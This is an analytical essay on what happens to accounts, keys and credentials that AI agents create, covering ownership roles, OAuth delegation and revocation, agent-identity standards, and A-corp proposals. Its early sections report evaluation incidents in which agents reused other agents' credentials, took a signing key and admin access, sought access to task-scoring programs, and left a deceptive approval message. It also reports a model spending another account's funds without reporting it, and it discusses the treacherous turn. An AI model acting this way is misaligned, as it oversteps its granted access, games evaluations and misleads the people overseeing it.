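| Hugging Face users' credentials | Found | A public dataset, then the message board | Agents in later evaluations | About 3 days after posting, for at least some |
| Artifactory signing key | Found | Readable storage in Artifactory | Agents on a different model | At least 6 days |
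| Artifactory administrator of 19 July | Created | Not stated | No reuse reported | About 8 hours |

None of the reused resources was granted to an individual agent. The closest case is the shared credential that OpenAI gave its agents for installing packages, which also let them write to the message board. The agents could not have kept the board going without that access to common storage.

Where a credential was stored also mattered more than its type. Passwords, tokens and signing keys have very different powers, but agents could pick up any of them once they were in a public or shared location. The society's project folder is a small example of this.

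Agents had more reason to search such places for another agent's password when they had no straightforward way to finish a task. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22%) of them, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### Provision, help or debris

Later agents used what earlier agents left behind, but that doesn't show why the earlier agents left it. They may have meant to help later runs or agents running at the same time, or they may not have cleaned up. If an earlier agent reasoned about future runs, that would be good evidence that it meant to help them. Effort that could not benefit the agent's own run would also be good evidence, although an agent might make the same effort to help others running at the same time.

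METR has the best evidence on this. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the reuse of the signing key on 19 July was outside the scope of their review.

Agents running at the same time helped each other a great deal. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. They answered each other's questions, divided up work and usually asked for nothing in return. Some gave up the chance to pass their own test to run an experiment for the others.

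Helping was seldom the whole explanation, though. METR used AI agents to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour, allowing several labels for each:

- 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that would score their tasks.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts.
- 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.
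- 21 wanted to help other agents or strengthen the group.

The 66 are the most relevant to power-seeking, because credentials can serve many purposes besides the task. But METR did not have time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, also did most of the analysis, and METR could not rule out that it had lied or been misleading.

The clearest handover to a successor took place on 9 July. An agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, and with much more of its budget left. While both were running, it asked for the older agent's notes. The older agent sent a compressed file of its findings and wrote in its reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". The handover was deliberate, but the older agent had not prepared for it and made it only when asked.

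Other agents set up scripts that, after the agent had stopped, would report to the board how a task was scored. The agent could gain nothing from its script, and METR paraphrases one agent as calling this altruistic. These scripts come closer than the handover to planning beyond the end of a run. However, they passed on information, and did so to agents that were already at work and waiting for it.

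Agents also stored notes for themselves on the board, where everyone else using it could read them. OpenAI's test machines sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory but left its messages on the board. Agents seem to have begun saving backups of their notes there for this reason. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

Agents could often understand each other's notes even when the notes seemed to contain too little context. METR suggests this may be because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. If so, an agent can leave a usable message for a later copy of itself without trying to.

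What agents make for immediate use can also serve later agents. On 13 July, agents worried about impersonation began signing their messages cryptographically. METR noticed that a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the method, but did not investigate because this happened after the period it was studying. The first group's worry about impersonation is enough to explain why it began signing messages.

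The GitHub instructions AISI reported are the strongest evidence of an agent deliberately providing for others, since it wrote them so that other agents could reuse its accounts. But AISI describes the behaviour as collaboration between agents under test at the same time, although it calls the agents that followed the instructions "subsequent". The writer may have been addressing any agent that happened to read them. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, also mentions a message left "for the next AI agent to read", which falsely claimed that a code change had approval. The message appears among the agent's attempts to get the change accepted, so it was probably meant to deceive somebody's coding agent rather than to help a successor.

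The token that GPT-5.6 Sol used could have been left over from earlier work or been part of an offer to share, and neither AISI nor OpenAI says which. It is also unclear why an agent stored the signing key where it did. The key was beside decryption material and working code, which resembles the bundles of files that agents were sharing that week, but an agent could also have put everything there for its own convenience. OpenAI gives no indication that the agents expected a different model to arrive six days later. The reasoning of the agent that stored the key might settle the question. METR's review covered the day agents took the key, but the researchers were unsure whether or how the agents had used the administrator credentials they gained.

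## Who owns an account that an agent opened

The agents that found the Artifactory signing key could create credentials with it, but that did not make them Artifactory's owners. Owning an online account involves four roles, which one person usually fills when opening an account for themselves. The owner of record is whoever is listed as the holder in the provider's records. The credential holder can sign in. The payer funds the account. The legally bound party owes the fees and must follow the terms. When an agent opens the account, a different party can fill each role.

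According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a single action by an agent may involve four separate entities: the user who requested the task, the software that chose the action, the system that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. If the service checks only the credential, an agent with broad access can do something for a user that the user has no right to do. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

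### When the employee leaves

Suppose the society's events officer started the run, and the agent typed the officer's name into the web host's sign-up form. Six weeks later, after the conference has ended, the officer takes a job elsewhere.

| Role | Who has it after the officer leaves | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of record | The former officer | Asking the host to restore access or close the account |
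| Credential holder | Anyone with the project folder or a copy of it | Changing or deleting the site |
| Payer | The society | Stopping the payments |
| Party legally bound | Probably the society, and perhaps the officer too | Cancelling the contract, and owing the fees until then |

On the officer's last day, the society closes the officer's work login and email address. This has no effect on the hosting account, because the agent opened it with a free mailbox. The site stays up, and the host charges the society's card again the next month.

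A treasurer who asks the host to close the account can show that the society pays for it, but the host's records name someone else. The host has good reason to hesitate, because if payment were enough, anyone who had once paid a friend's bill could delete the friend's website. It may require confirmation from the officer or a code sent to the forgotten mailbox. The officer, though no longer involved in the society, might persuade the host to restore their access.

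The treasurer's best option is to use the password file. Whoever signs in can usually change the name, contact address and card on the account, and can often become the owner of record within a few minutes. Anyone else who had copied the file could do the same.

An agent can also leave behind an account registered to someone who does not exist. In AISI's tests, one agent opened a GitHub account in the name of an invented person, so the registered owner can't hand the account over or ask GitHub to close it.

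### Agents that act for a user

One of the two main ways organisations keep a person responsible for an agent is delegation, in which the agent acts under a user's authority and its token names them both. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange, provides for this. For example, if a society's events officer has an agent update the membership database this way, the token names both the officer and the agent.

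1. The agent's program sends two tokens to the society's authorisation server, the system that issues its tokens. One identifies the officer and the other identifies the agent.
2. The server checks whether this agent may act for this officer and issues a new token. Its subject field names the officer, and its "act" field (short for "actor") names the agent.
3. The database reads both names. It can apply the officer's permissions and record that the agent made the change.

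The standard also allows a token that names only the officer. The database would then log the agent's changes as the officer's, and nobody could later tell which of the two had made a change. Bengio and colleagues report a growing consensus against this among researchers, who want agents to prove both who they are and what they are authorized to do.

An agent may pass part of its work to a second agent. Under RFC 8693, a token can list earlier actors as well as the current one, but the service must base its decision only on the user and the current actor. Otsuka and colleagues argue that each handover should narrow the permissions. They find no deployed standard for verifying a whole chain of handovers, so a service may have to trust that every earlier step was proper.

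Delegation also works only where the service accepts such tokens. The web host's sign-up form had a field for one name and no way to show that an agent was filling it in for an officer acting on behalf of a society.

### Agents with their own identity and a human sponsor

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and record separately who is responsible for it. Microsoft does this in Entra Agent ID, part of the Entra service that organisations use to manage staff logins. Organisations create each agent identity from a template called a blueprint. According to the security company Semperis, disabling the blueprint disables every identity made from it, so an administrator can stop all copies of a faulty agent at once.

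Microsoft Entra separates two roles that people often both call "owner". An owner manages the agent's credentials and settings, while a sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. Every new agent identity must have at least one sponsor, but owners are optional.

If a user creates an agent identity through a program and names no sponsor, the user normally becomes the sponsor. A program that creates one without a user must name a person or a group as the sponsor. Microsoft does not make agent administrators sponsors by default, because they could become responsible for many agents they had only set up for other people.

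A sponsor can disable an agent identity or delete it in a way that allows recovery, but cannot change its settings or switch it back on. Microsoft clarified this last limit in a documentation change recorded by Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). Since owners are optional, a sponsor who disables the wrong agent may need an administrator to undo the mistake. The restriction is sensible because a sponsor who knows little about the technology can do little harm beyond stopping an agent unnecessarily.

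The protection is weaker for the ordinary user accounts that some agents also receive so that they can use services designed for people. Microsoft does not require these accounts to have a sponsor, and a sponsor assigned to one cannot change it. Microsoft recommends relying mainly on the sponsor of the agent identity.

### Departures, replacements and new models

The two arrangements have different effects when something changes.

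| Change | Agent acting under a user's delegation | Agent with its own identity and a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| The user or sponsor leaves | Access should end after the organisation disables the user's login and the current tokens expire | The agent keeps working, and somebody has to take over as sponsor |
| Another agent replaces it | The new agent needs a token that names it as the actor | The new agent gets a new identity, or takes over the old one with all its access |
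| The model changes | The token still works, because it names the agent and not the model | The identity and its access stay the same |

Delegation makes departures simpler unless other people depend on the agent's work. If the officer's agent copied new bookings into the membership database every night, the copying would stop soon after the officer left, possibly in the week of the conference. An agent with its own identity would keep running, but it might do so for years after everyone had forgotten its purpose.

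When a sponsor leaves, Microsoft's automated tasks can email the sponsor's manager and any co-sponsors, and transfer the sponsorship to the manager. An administrator has to select these tasks when setting up the procedure. However, Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such procedures a departing sponsor's agent identities "silently transfer". Some transfer therefore seems to happen either way, and an organisation would do well to test what its own system does.

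A silent transfer would satisfy the rule that every agent has a sponsor, but it could still leave an account orphaned, because the new sponsor might not know that the agent exists. This is more likely when there are many agents to track. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human identity in the organisations studied. That figure covers all kinds of programs, not just AI agents, but if an organisation with that ratio divided them equally, each employee would be responsible for 144. An organisation can name a group as sponsor so that the role stays filled when one person leaves, but each member may then assume that someone else is checking.

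Neither arrangement adjusts automatically when an agent's model changes. An organisation may have tested an agent with one model before giving it access to the membership database, and the next model might use that access differently. Bengio and colleagues propose that model developers signal material changes, such as fine-tuning or an increase in capability. Organisations would then carry out "re-attestation", a fresh check that the agent still matches its credentials. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, but re-attestation would at least give somebody a reason to test the agent again.

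Even a well-run system of sponsors covers only the organisation's own records. If the society had used Entra, deleting the agent identity would not have closed the hosting account or changed the name in the host's files, but the sponsor would have been an obvious person to ask about the account.

### What NIST and the Singapore Consensus leave open

Official bodies have so far described these problems more than they have solved them. In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should handle delegation to agents, and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's so that the person can approve its actions. They also ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether to tie its identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The public comment period closed on 2 April.

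The project they propose would begin with agents inside enterprises, where an organisation can see and control more of what happens. It would not at first cover outside agents from untrusted sources. Its early results would therefore be more useful to the society than to the web host, whose customers' agents all come from outside.

The System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a standard under consideration, automates creating, updating and removing identities across several systems. With it, the society could have avoided some of the manual work when the officer left. The society still could not have used it to find an account that the agent opened through a public form, because it had no record linking that account to the officer.

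NIST intends to publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. In April, Otsuka and colleagues judged that the concept paper offered direction but no guidance on implementation. In July, Bengio and colleagues still cited the paper when describing the US position.

In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call for credentials that are limited in scope and time and that agents cannot transfer.

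The paper leaves open the choice between expiry, transfer and fresh approval for an agent that outlives its session. Each would have caused the society some difficulty. If the hosting password had expired when the officer's session ended, nobody could have corrected the site before the conference. If it had passed automatically to the officer's manager, the manager might not have known about it. Fresh approval would have required somebody to ask for it, and by then the officer had left.

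A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent's credential expire unless a named successor renews it, and to transfer the account to that successor. The companion report raises the question only for credentials, but the continuing bills come from the account.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, deployment method and certification. A web host could use the platform to find out who made an agent, but these entries alone would not show who had asked the agent to open an account.

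### Why the agent is not a party to the contract

A contract needs parties that can hold rights and owe duties. People and companies can, because the law gives them legal personality. An AI agent has no legal personality, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so any authority it has must come from a person or an organisation. The web host could not recover an unpaid $12 by suing the agent, which cannot be a defendant and has no assets to collect.

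The law of agency concerns persons who act for others, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

US electronic-transactions law can also attribute an agent's acts to the person using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of acting without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or read the terms. The Act attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the official commentary, includes acts carried out through the person's electronic agent. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract does not lose its legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped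 to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound.

By accepting the host's terms, the society's agent therefore probably bound the society, which had set the task and supplied the card. The officer may be bound as well. Under ordinary agency law, an employee who makes a contract without revealing that it is for an employer generally becomes a party to it. The host saw only the officer's name, so it could pursue the officer for unpaid bills even after they had left. The officer has as much reason as the treasurer to correct the host's files before leaving.

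These statutes date from around 2000, when an electronic agent was typically a program that followed fixed rules. They give less guidance when an agent does something its user never intended. Suppose the society's agent had signed up for three years of hosting. The society would argue that it had authorised only a site for one conference, and the host would argue that the society chose to use the agent and should bear the cost of its mistakes.

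Otsuka and colleagues find no jurisdiction with an established liability framework for autonomous agents. They add that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. The host's argument seems stronger if it could not have known about the limit, because the society could have restricted the agent or the card in advance.

### Companies run by AI agents

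*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company through which agents could act, called an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It would have human owners and AI managers, and it could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Company law makes this difficult in some places, such as Delaware, which requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. Wyoming and Tennessee, however, already recognise some organisations that people govern through software.

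The human owner would give an AI manager a private key, and any act signed with it would legally be the company's. The manager could issue other agents tokens that grant narrower powers. In one example, one copy of a model may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may authorise purchases of up to $100. A public register would list the company's owner and public keys, so a web host could check a signature and its limits almost instantly.

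This would settle the dispute over the three-year hosting contract. If the signature was valid and within the registered limits, the company would be bound even if one of its agents had misunderstood the task. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to use such companies for public-facing actions, and would require businesses to check their credentials.

The company would be the hosting account's owner of record, its payer and the party legally bound, and the company's AI manager would hold the credential. None of this would change when the officer left. But the company would outlast the task, and somebody would have to remember to wind it up. A separate company would require too much administration for a $12 website. Arbel and colleagues see registration costs as a useful deterrent to setting up a separate company for every agent, so the society might keep one company for all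 its agents.

Besides tracing an agent's actions to a person, the proposal has the more ambitious purpose of letting the law influence agents directly. Arbel and colleagues want this because the people using agents will often be unable to foresee or prevent what the agents do. Courts would then need to know which running copies of which models had acted together towards the same goals. Otherwise, a penalty might fall on agents that had nothing to do with the harm and leave the responsible ones unaffected.

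Their solution relies on control of resources. An agent needs money, permissions and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and it cannot run without computing power. If it can hold these things only through a company, a court can make its goals harder to achieve by taking the company's assets. The agents in charge would then have reason to obey the law and to share their most powerful keys only with agents whose goals match their own. Companies that shared keys carelessly would tend to lose their assets and fail. Over time, each surviving company should behave like a single agent with consistent goals, without anybody having to examine or count the models inside it.

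Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents' need for resources gives the law leverage over them. They assume only that agents behave as if they had goals and took losses into account, not that agents feel fear or desire. AI safety researchers usually treat the need for resources as a danger, because it gives agents a reason to acquire more.

The leverage also depends on agents being unable to get resources elsewhere. In the Sepolia case, OpenAI's model had no money of its own and spent somebody else's. A legitimate wallet might have prevented this, which supports the proposal. But an agent whose company had lost all its assets would have no money either, and might also spend somebody else's. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered companies, which they could sue for payment. They admit that some businesses prefer anonymous customers, which is one reason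 they want registration to be compulsory.

### The risk of letting agents own funds

The most serious objection is that an agent might behave well only until it no longer needs to. It could run a profitable company lawfully for years, build up money and computing power, and turn against people once it expected to succeed. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. The threat of confiscation can deter an agent that expects a court to be able to carry it out. It would be least effective against an agent powerful enough to ignore the court, and the company would have helped the agent gain that power.

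Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps cannot solve this problem alone. They reply that a misaligned agent would try to gather resources anyway, in ways that are harder to see, and that a lawful route to wealth would make breaking the law less attractive. They also expect other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order to help defend it.

The point about visibility is persuasive, because regulators could watch a registered company's holdings grow and intervene early. But this supports recording what agents control, which can be done without letting them accumulate it. The hope that other A-corps would intervene is weaker, because many of them might run on the same model and share its faults. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require more varied training methods to avoid this.

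Even without a sudden betrayal, successful A-corps could gradually come to control much of the economy, leaving people with less and less influence over it. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax the companies, share out the proceeds and exclude AI from critical sectors. This is plausible as long as governments can still enforce such rules against very large companies.

Human owners could limit the accumulation by taking the profits as dividends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, but think some owners would let successful agents spend part of the assets on the agents' own goals, as a kind of salary. A salary would give an agent whose goals differed from its owner's more to lose if a court took the company's money, but it would also give the agent independent spending power, which is the danger identified in the objection.

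The public register, the limited keys and the named human owner would work without such a salary. The society could use them to show the web host who was responsible for its agent, and still keep the hosting account and the $20 in its own name.

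## How access is withdrawn when the task ends

If the hosting account is in the society's name, the society has the right to close it, but someone still has to do so. The agent's passwords, keys and card keep working after the agent is stopped, so the treasurer has to withdraw access separately at each company.

### What each measure ends

| Measure | What it ends | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
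| Deleting a local copy of a key | Use of that copy | The key itself and every other copy |
| Revoking a token | Use of that token, and often of others from the same approval | The account, and any keys that somebody created with the token |
| Disabling an account | Sign-ins, until somebody enables it again | Its data, its charges and sometimes its API keys |
| Closing an account | The account and normally its keys | Unpaid bills, and other accounts that use it for password resets |
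| Cancelling a contract | Future charges, from the date in the terms | The account, perhaps on a free plan, and the stored card |
| Moving funds | The old key's control of that money | The old key, which controls anything that arrives later |

Deleting a local copy of a key doesn't withdraw access, though people can easily confuse the two. If a volunteer deletes the project folder, the maps service still accepts the key from the booking page, and the society loses the passwords that were its easiest way to sign in and delete that key. The society should revoke the key at the maps service first, then delete the local copies.

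Disabling is useful because it is reversible. If the treasurer disables a key and part of the site stops working, they can re-enable the key within minutes. If they had deleted it, they would have to create a new key and edit the page. But a disabled account may still cost money, so it shouldn't stay disabled indefinitely.

### Revoking a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way for a program to give up an OAuth token. For example, an agent could use it to give up its refresh token after copying a conference timetable from an online calendar.

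1. The agent's program sends the token to a revocation address at the company that issued it, and identifies itself.
2. The company checks that it issued the token to this program, and refuses the request if it did not.
3. The company invalidates the token immediately, although some of its servers may learn of the change slightly later than others.
4. If the company can revoke access tokens, it should also invalidate those that came from the same approval.
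5. The company replies with a success code. If it replies instead that the service is unavailable, the program must assume that the token still exists, and can try again later.

The standard requires companies to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Revoking only an access token may achieve little, because the company may leave the refresh token working, and the program can then use it to get a new access token.

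A treasurer who finds the token after the run would have to send the revocation request as the agent's program, which few could do. Users can instead withdraw their approval, typically on the provider's page listing the programs with access. Lodderstedt and colleagues wanted programs to revoke their own tokens partly because users may not know that an old approval is still valid.

### The remaining window

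A program can't use a revoked refresh token to get new access tokens, but its last access token may still work. Some access tokens contain their own permissions, expiry time and signature. A calendar service, for example, can check such a token without contacting the company that issued it, so it may accept the token until the token expires, even if the approval has already ended.

Suppose the program obtained a 60-minute access token at 12:00, and somebody revoked the refresh token at 12:10. If the calendar service checks only the access token's signature and expiry time, it will accept the token until 13:00, 50 minutes after the revocation.

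A token that lasts *L* minutes and is *a* minutes old at revocation can work for another *L* − *a* minutes. If the program had renewed its one-hour token just before the revocation, the new token could work for almost another hour. If revocations came at random moments within the hour, the average remaining time would be 30 minutes. Five-minute tokens would cut the longest window to five minutes, but the program would have to renew them 12 times an hour.

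The service can shorten the window by asking the issuer about the token. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, describes how.

1. The agent presents its access token to the calendar service.
2. The service sends the token to the issuer and proves that it is entitled to ask.
3. The issuer checks whether the token has expired and whether anybody has revoked it, then answers that it is active or inactive.
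4. The service accepts or refuses the agent's request.

If the token is active, the answer can include the user, the program, the permissions and the expiry time. The answer should not include a reason if the token is inactive.

Asking about every request takes time, so services may reuse an answer. A service that received "active" at 12:09 and reuses answers for five minutes will accept the token until 12:14, four minutes after the revocation. Richer forbids reusing an answer past the expiry time it contains, so if a service reuses answers for *c* minutes, the window is at most *c* or *L* − *a*, whichever is shorter.

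| How the service checks the token | Longest access after revocation at 12:10 |
|---|---|
| Signature and expiry time only | 50 minutes |
| Asks the issuer and reuses the answer for five minutes | 5 minutes |
| Asks the issuer about every request | None, apart from delays between the issuer's own servers |

The last two rows assume that the issuer invalidates the access token when it revokes the refresh token. If the issuer doesn't support this, it will still report the access token as active, and the window remains 50 minutes.

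Fifty minutes is more than enough time for an agent to create an API key, if the service allows that, and revoking the refresh token would not affect the key.

### Telling other services that access has ended

The OpenID Foundation (2025) designed the Shared Signals Framework so that one organisation can send security events to another without the recipient having to ask. These events can concern people, devices or automated users that both organisations manage.

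*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a set of these events. Suppose the society gives its agent a login at an identity provider, a company that handles sign-ins for other services, and the agent uses it to sign in to a booking service.

1. The identity provider and the booking service agree to exchange events.
2. After the task, the society ends the agent's session at the identity provider.
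3. The provider sends the booking service a "session revoked" event, which identifies the session and may include the time and the reason.
4. The booking service finds the matching session and ends it.

The service can't act until the event arrives, so such a system can also leave a short window in which access continues after the session ends. In one sample message in the specification, the provider issued the event 168 seconds after the session ended, though those times are only illustrative.

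Another event reports that somebody has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. The specification lists passwords, PINs, certificates and several kinds of sign-in device. It doesn't list API keys, but two companies can agree to add them. The specification also has an event for new sessions, which a service can use to keep an inventory of them. That could help an organisation find where its agents are still signed in.

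*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a more direct method called OpenID Provider Commands. The identity provider sends a service an instruction, such as "Unauthorize", to end a particular user's session.

The framework and CAEP are finished standards, and the OpenID Foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta among their adopters. Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real time digital identity security signals* reports that nine companies, including Google, showed implementations at an industry conference in London in 2025. In July 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) published minimum requirements for products that exchange events about revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that break security rules. A product does not have to support all three uses, so a buyer should ask which ones it covers.

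These standards would do little for the society's existing accounts. They connect organisations that have agreed to cooperate, but the society's agent joined the web host through a public sign-up form, so the host has no identity provider from which to receive updates about this customer.

### Withdrawal along a chain of agents

Withdrawing access is harder when one agent has passed rights to another. Suppose the treasurer authorises a booking agent through the society's authorisation server. The booking agent gets a narrower token for a messaging agent that reminds people about the conference. The messaging agent uses that token to create an API key at a text-message service, so that it can send reminders every morning.

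After the conference, the treasurer withdraws the booking agent's approval.

| Credential | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Booking agent's refresh token | Stops working | The society's server issued it and can revoke it |
| Messaging agent's token | Stops working only if the server links it to the booking agent's approval | The server has to know which later tokens depend on that approval |
| API key at the text-message service | Keeps working | The service issued the key and checks it against its own list |

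The withdrawal does not cancel the key at the text-message service. The society's server can't revoke the key because it did not issue it and may have no record of it. The service could delete the key, but nobody has told the service that the approval has ended. Even if the server sent a CAEP event, the service would need a record of which session created the key and a rule to delete the key when that session ended.

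Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, make access difficult to withdraw. They let an agent create a token with narrower permissions for another agent without contacting the issuer. This suits groups of agents that change quickly, but the issuer may not know which tokens exist. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation along such chains of delegation as "largely unsolved". Exchanging tokens through a central server makes revocation simpler but slows each handover.

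Because a credential may be revoked late, the white paper suggests limiting how many times it can be used. If 80 people have booked and each needs one reminder, the society could limit the key to 80 messages. After the last reminder, the key would stop working even if nobody revoked it. A fixed limit would work badly for the maps key, because the society can't predict how often visitors will load the page.

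### What recent papers propose

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) discusses an existing scheme called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the agents below it lose their access. For example, if a messaging agent needed a new proof from its parent booking agent every five minutes, it would lose access within about five minutes of the last proof. The paper calls the time between the parent's last proof and the loss of access a "zombie window". The limit on its length holds only under the scheme's assumptions about timing and keys.

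A scheme like this suits helpers that should stop when their parent stops, but not credentials that must outlast the agent, such as the society's maps key.

An agent can also have more than one parent. Suppose the booking agent and a newsletter agent both authorise the messaging agent, and the treasurer withdraws only the booking agent's authority. Removing all the messaging agent's access would stop the newsletter, but leaving it unchanged would let the agent keep reading the bookings. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link, so that the messaging agent loses only the rights that came solely through the booking agent. According to Zhu and Wang, related work examines how much authorisation history a system must keep to work out the correct rights after a revocation.

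If the booking agent appears to be compromised, the messaging agent may still hold a valid token that nobody has revoked. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues that a system covering the whole chain has to specify whether the messaging agent's access should shrink immediately in that case. Reducing access early is safer, but a false alarm could stop the reminders on the morning of the conference.

Someone also has to decide what happens to work that a provider accepted before the rights were withdrawn. Zhu and Wang suggest letting the work finish, blocking its effects, or attaching it to an authority that is still valid. If the text-message service had queued 80 reminders before the treasurer withdrew access, the treasurer could let them go out, stop them, or approve them again under the society's own account.

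The evidence that these methods work is limited. I treat the protocol from Zhu and Wang, the heartbeat scheme, *VERA* and *Agent-ZTA* as designs, not as proof that withdrawal reaches the end of a real chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, still lists revocation across several agents as an open problem.

### Closing out the conference site

The society's agent worked alone, so the treasurer can deal with each account directly. Suppose the run took place on 1 June, the conference is from 22 to 24 June, and the host will charge the next $12 on 1 July. The treasurer does the first three steps on 1 June and the rest after the conference.

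1. Stop anything that could create new access. The treasurer ends the run and any scheduled jobs, changes the hosting and maps passwords, signs out existing sessions and freezes the card. The site stays up because the society has paid for June. If the treasurer deleted keys first, an agent that was still running could create more, much as OpenAI's agents could have replaced deleted administrator accounts while they held a working signing key.
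2. Keep what the site still needs. It needs the hosting account and the maps key until 24 June, and both accounts depend on the mailbox. The treasurer also searches the mailbox for welcome messages and receipts, which may reveal accounts missing from the agent's file.
3. Transfer ownership. The treasurer puts the society's name and email address on the hosting and maps accounts. A provider may send a code to the old address before it accepts a new one, so this step can require the mailbox. Requesting a password reset afterwards shows whether the change worked.
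4. Revoke the keys. On 25 June the treasurer deletes the maps key at the maps service, and then removes the copies from the booking page and the project folder.
5. Cancel the subscription. The treasurer downloads the bookings, cancels the hosting plan before 1 July and saves the confirmation. Once any final charge or refund has gone through, the treasurer closes the hosting and maps accounts and then the card.
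6. Return the funds. The treasurer moves the $20 to an address that the society controls, checks that it has arrived, and only then deletes the old key.
7. Close the mailbox. The treasurer first checks that no account still uses the address and that no provider still has a final invoice to send.

The society pays $12 for hosting, compared with $156 if nobody acts for a year.

Only some of this order is essential. The treasurer must transfer the accounts before closing the mailbox, because a provider may send the confirmation code there. No other step depends on the $20, so the treasurer would do better to move it on 1 June, before anyone else finds the key in the project folder.

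A large organisation might use a different order for its own systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends first deleting the agent's central identity, then notifying connected services, removing the agent from their access lists, and transferring or shutting down whatever it owned. This works where administrators can reassign files and accounts without the agent's login. At an outside provider, the agent's login may be the only way to transfer an account, so the transfer has to come first.

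### Automatic expiry and cleanup by the agent

The treasurer's work takes an afternoon, which is a lot for a two-hour task. An organisation that runs agents every day would want to automate it, either by giving credentials an expiry date or by asking the agent to clean up before it stops.

Expiry doesn't depend on anyone remembering to revoke access, and it still works if the agent crashes. But somebody has to choose the date in advance. If the society postponed the conference by two weeks, a maps key set to expire on 24 June would stop working before the new date. Expiry also disables only the key, leaving the account and its subscription in place.

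While a run lasts, the agent has a record of the accounts it opened, so it can fit the cleanup to what happened, such as by cancelling an unused trial or returning unspent money. It can also revoke its own token once it has finished everything that needs the token. But a run that crashes or reaches its time limit may end before the cleanup starts.

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 short agent tasks a year, spread evenly, and each creates one key that nobody needs afterwards. The failure rate in this example is invented.

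| Method | Leftover keys working at a typical moment |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes the key, but fails in 5% of runs | 50 after one year and 100 after two |
| Each key expires after seven days | About 19 |
| Both | About 1 |

Combining cleanup with expiry works best, because the agent removes most keys immediately and the rest expire within a week. With cleanup alone, any keys the agent fails to remove accumulate. Expiry alone leaves about 19 keys active at any time, since 1,000 keys a year is roughly 19 a week.

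The table leaves out the damage from deleting the wrong thing. An agent that finished on 1 June and deleted every key it had created would have removed the map three weeks before the conference. It might also mistakenly conclude that a key is unused because nobody has visited the site yet. The society could tell the agent which resources to keep and until when, and have it disable any it is unsure about instead of deleting them. An agent should also leave alone anything it didn't create, such as last year's webmaster's account.

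An agent needs permission to delete things in order to clean up, and that permission creates its own risk. An agent that can close the hosting account after the conference can also close it by mistake on the morning the conference opens. The society could have the agent list what should be closed and the treasurer approve each closure. In a larger organisation, the agent's sponsor could give that approval.

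An agent's report that it has finished cleaning up is weak evidence, even if the agent is honest. Under the revocation standard, an issuer returns the same success code whether it revokes a token or receives an invalid one. If an agent left out the last character of a token, it could get that code and report success while the real token still worked. Checking the same incomplete token afterwards wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the issuer returns "inactive" both for revoked tokens and for ones that don't exist.

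The agent's report can also leave out something important. In the Sepolia case, OpenAI's model didn't mention that it had spent another account's balance. The treasurer should therefore compare the report with records the agent didn't write, such as the maps service's list of keys, the host's billing page and the card statement. These records wouldn't show a free account that the agent never mentioned, but the account's welcome message might still be in the mailbox.

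## Whether lasting resources are a form of power-seeking

If an agent's cleanup report leaves out a working account, the agent may have lost track of it or kept it for later. Long before language models could open accounts, AI safety researchers argued that capable agents should tend to gather and keep money, access and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means, or instruments.

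### Why many goals favour resources

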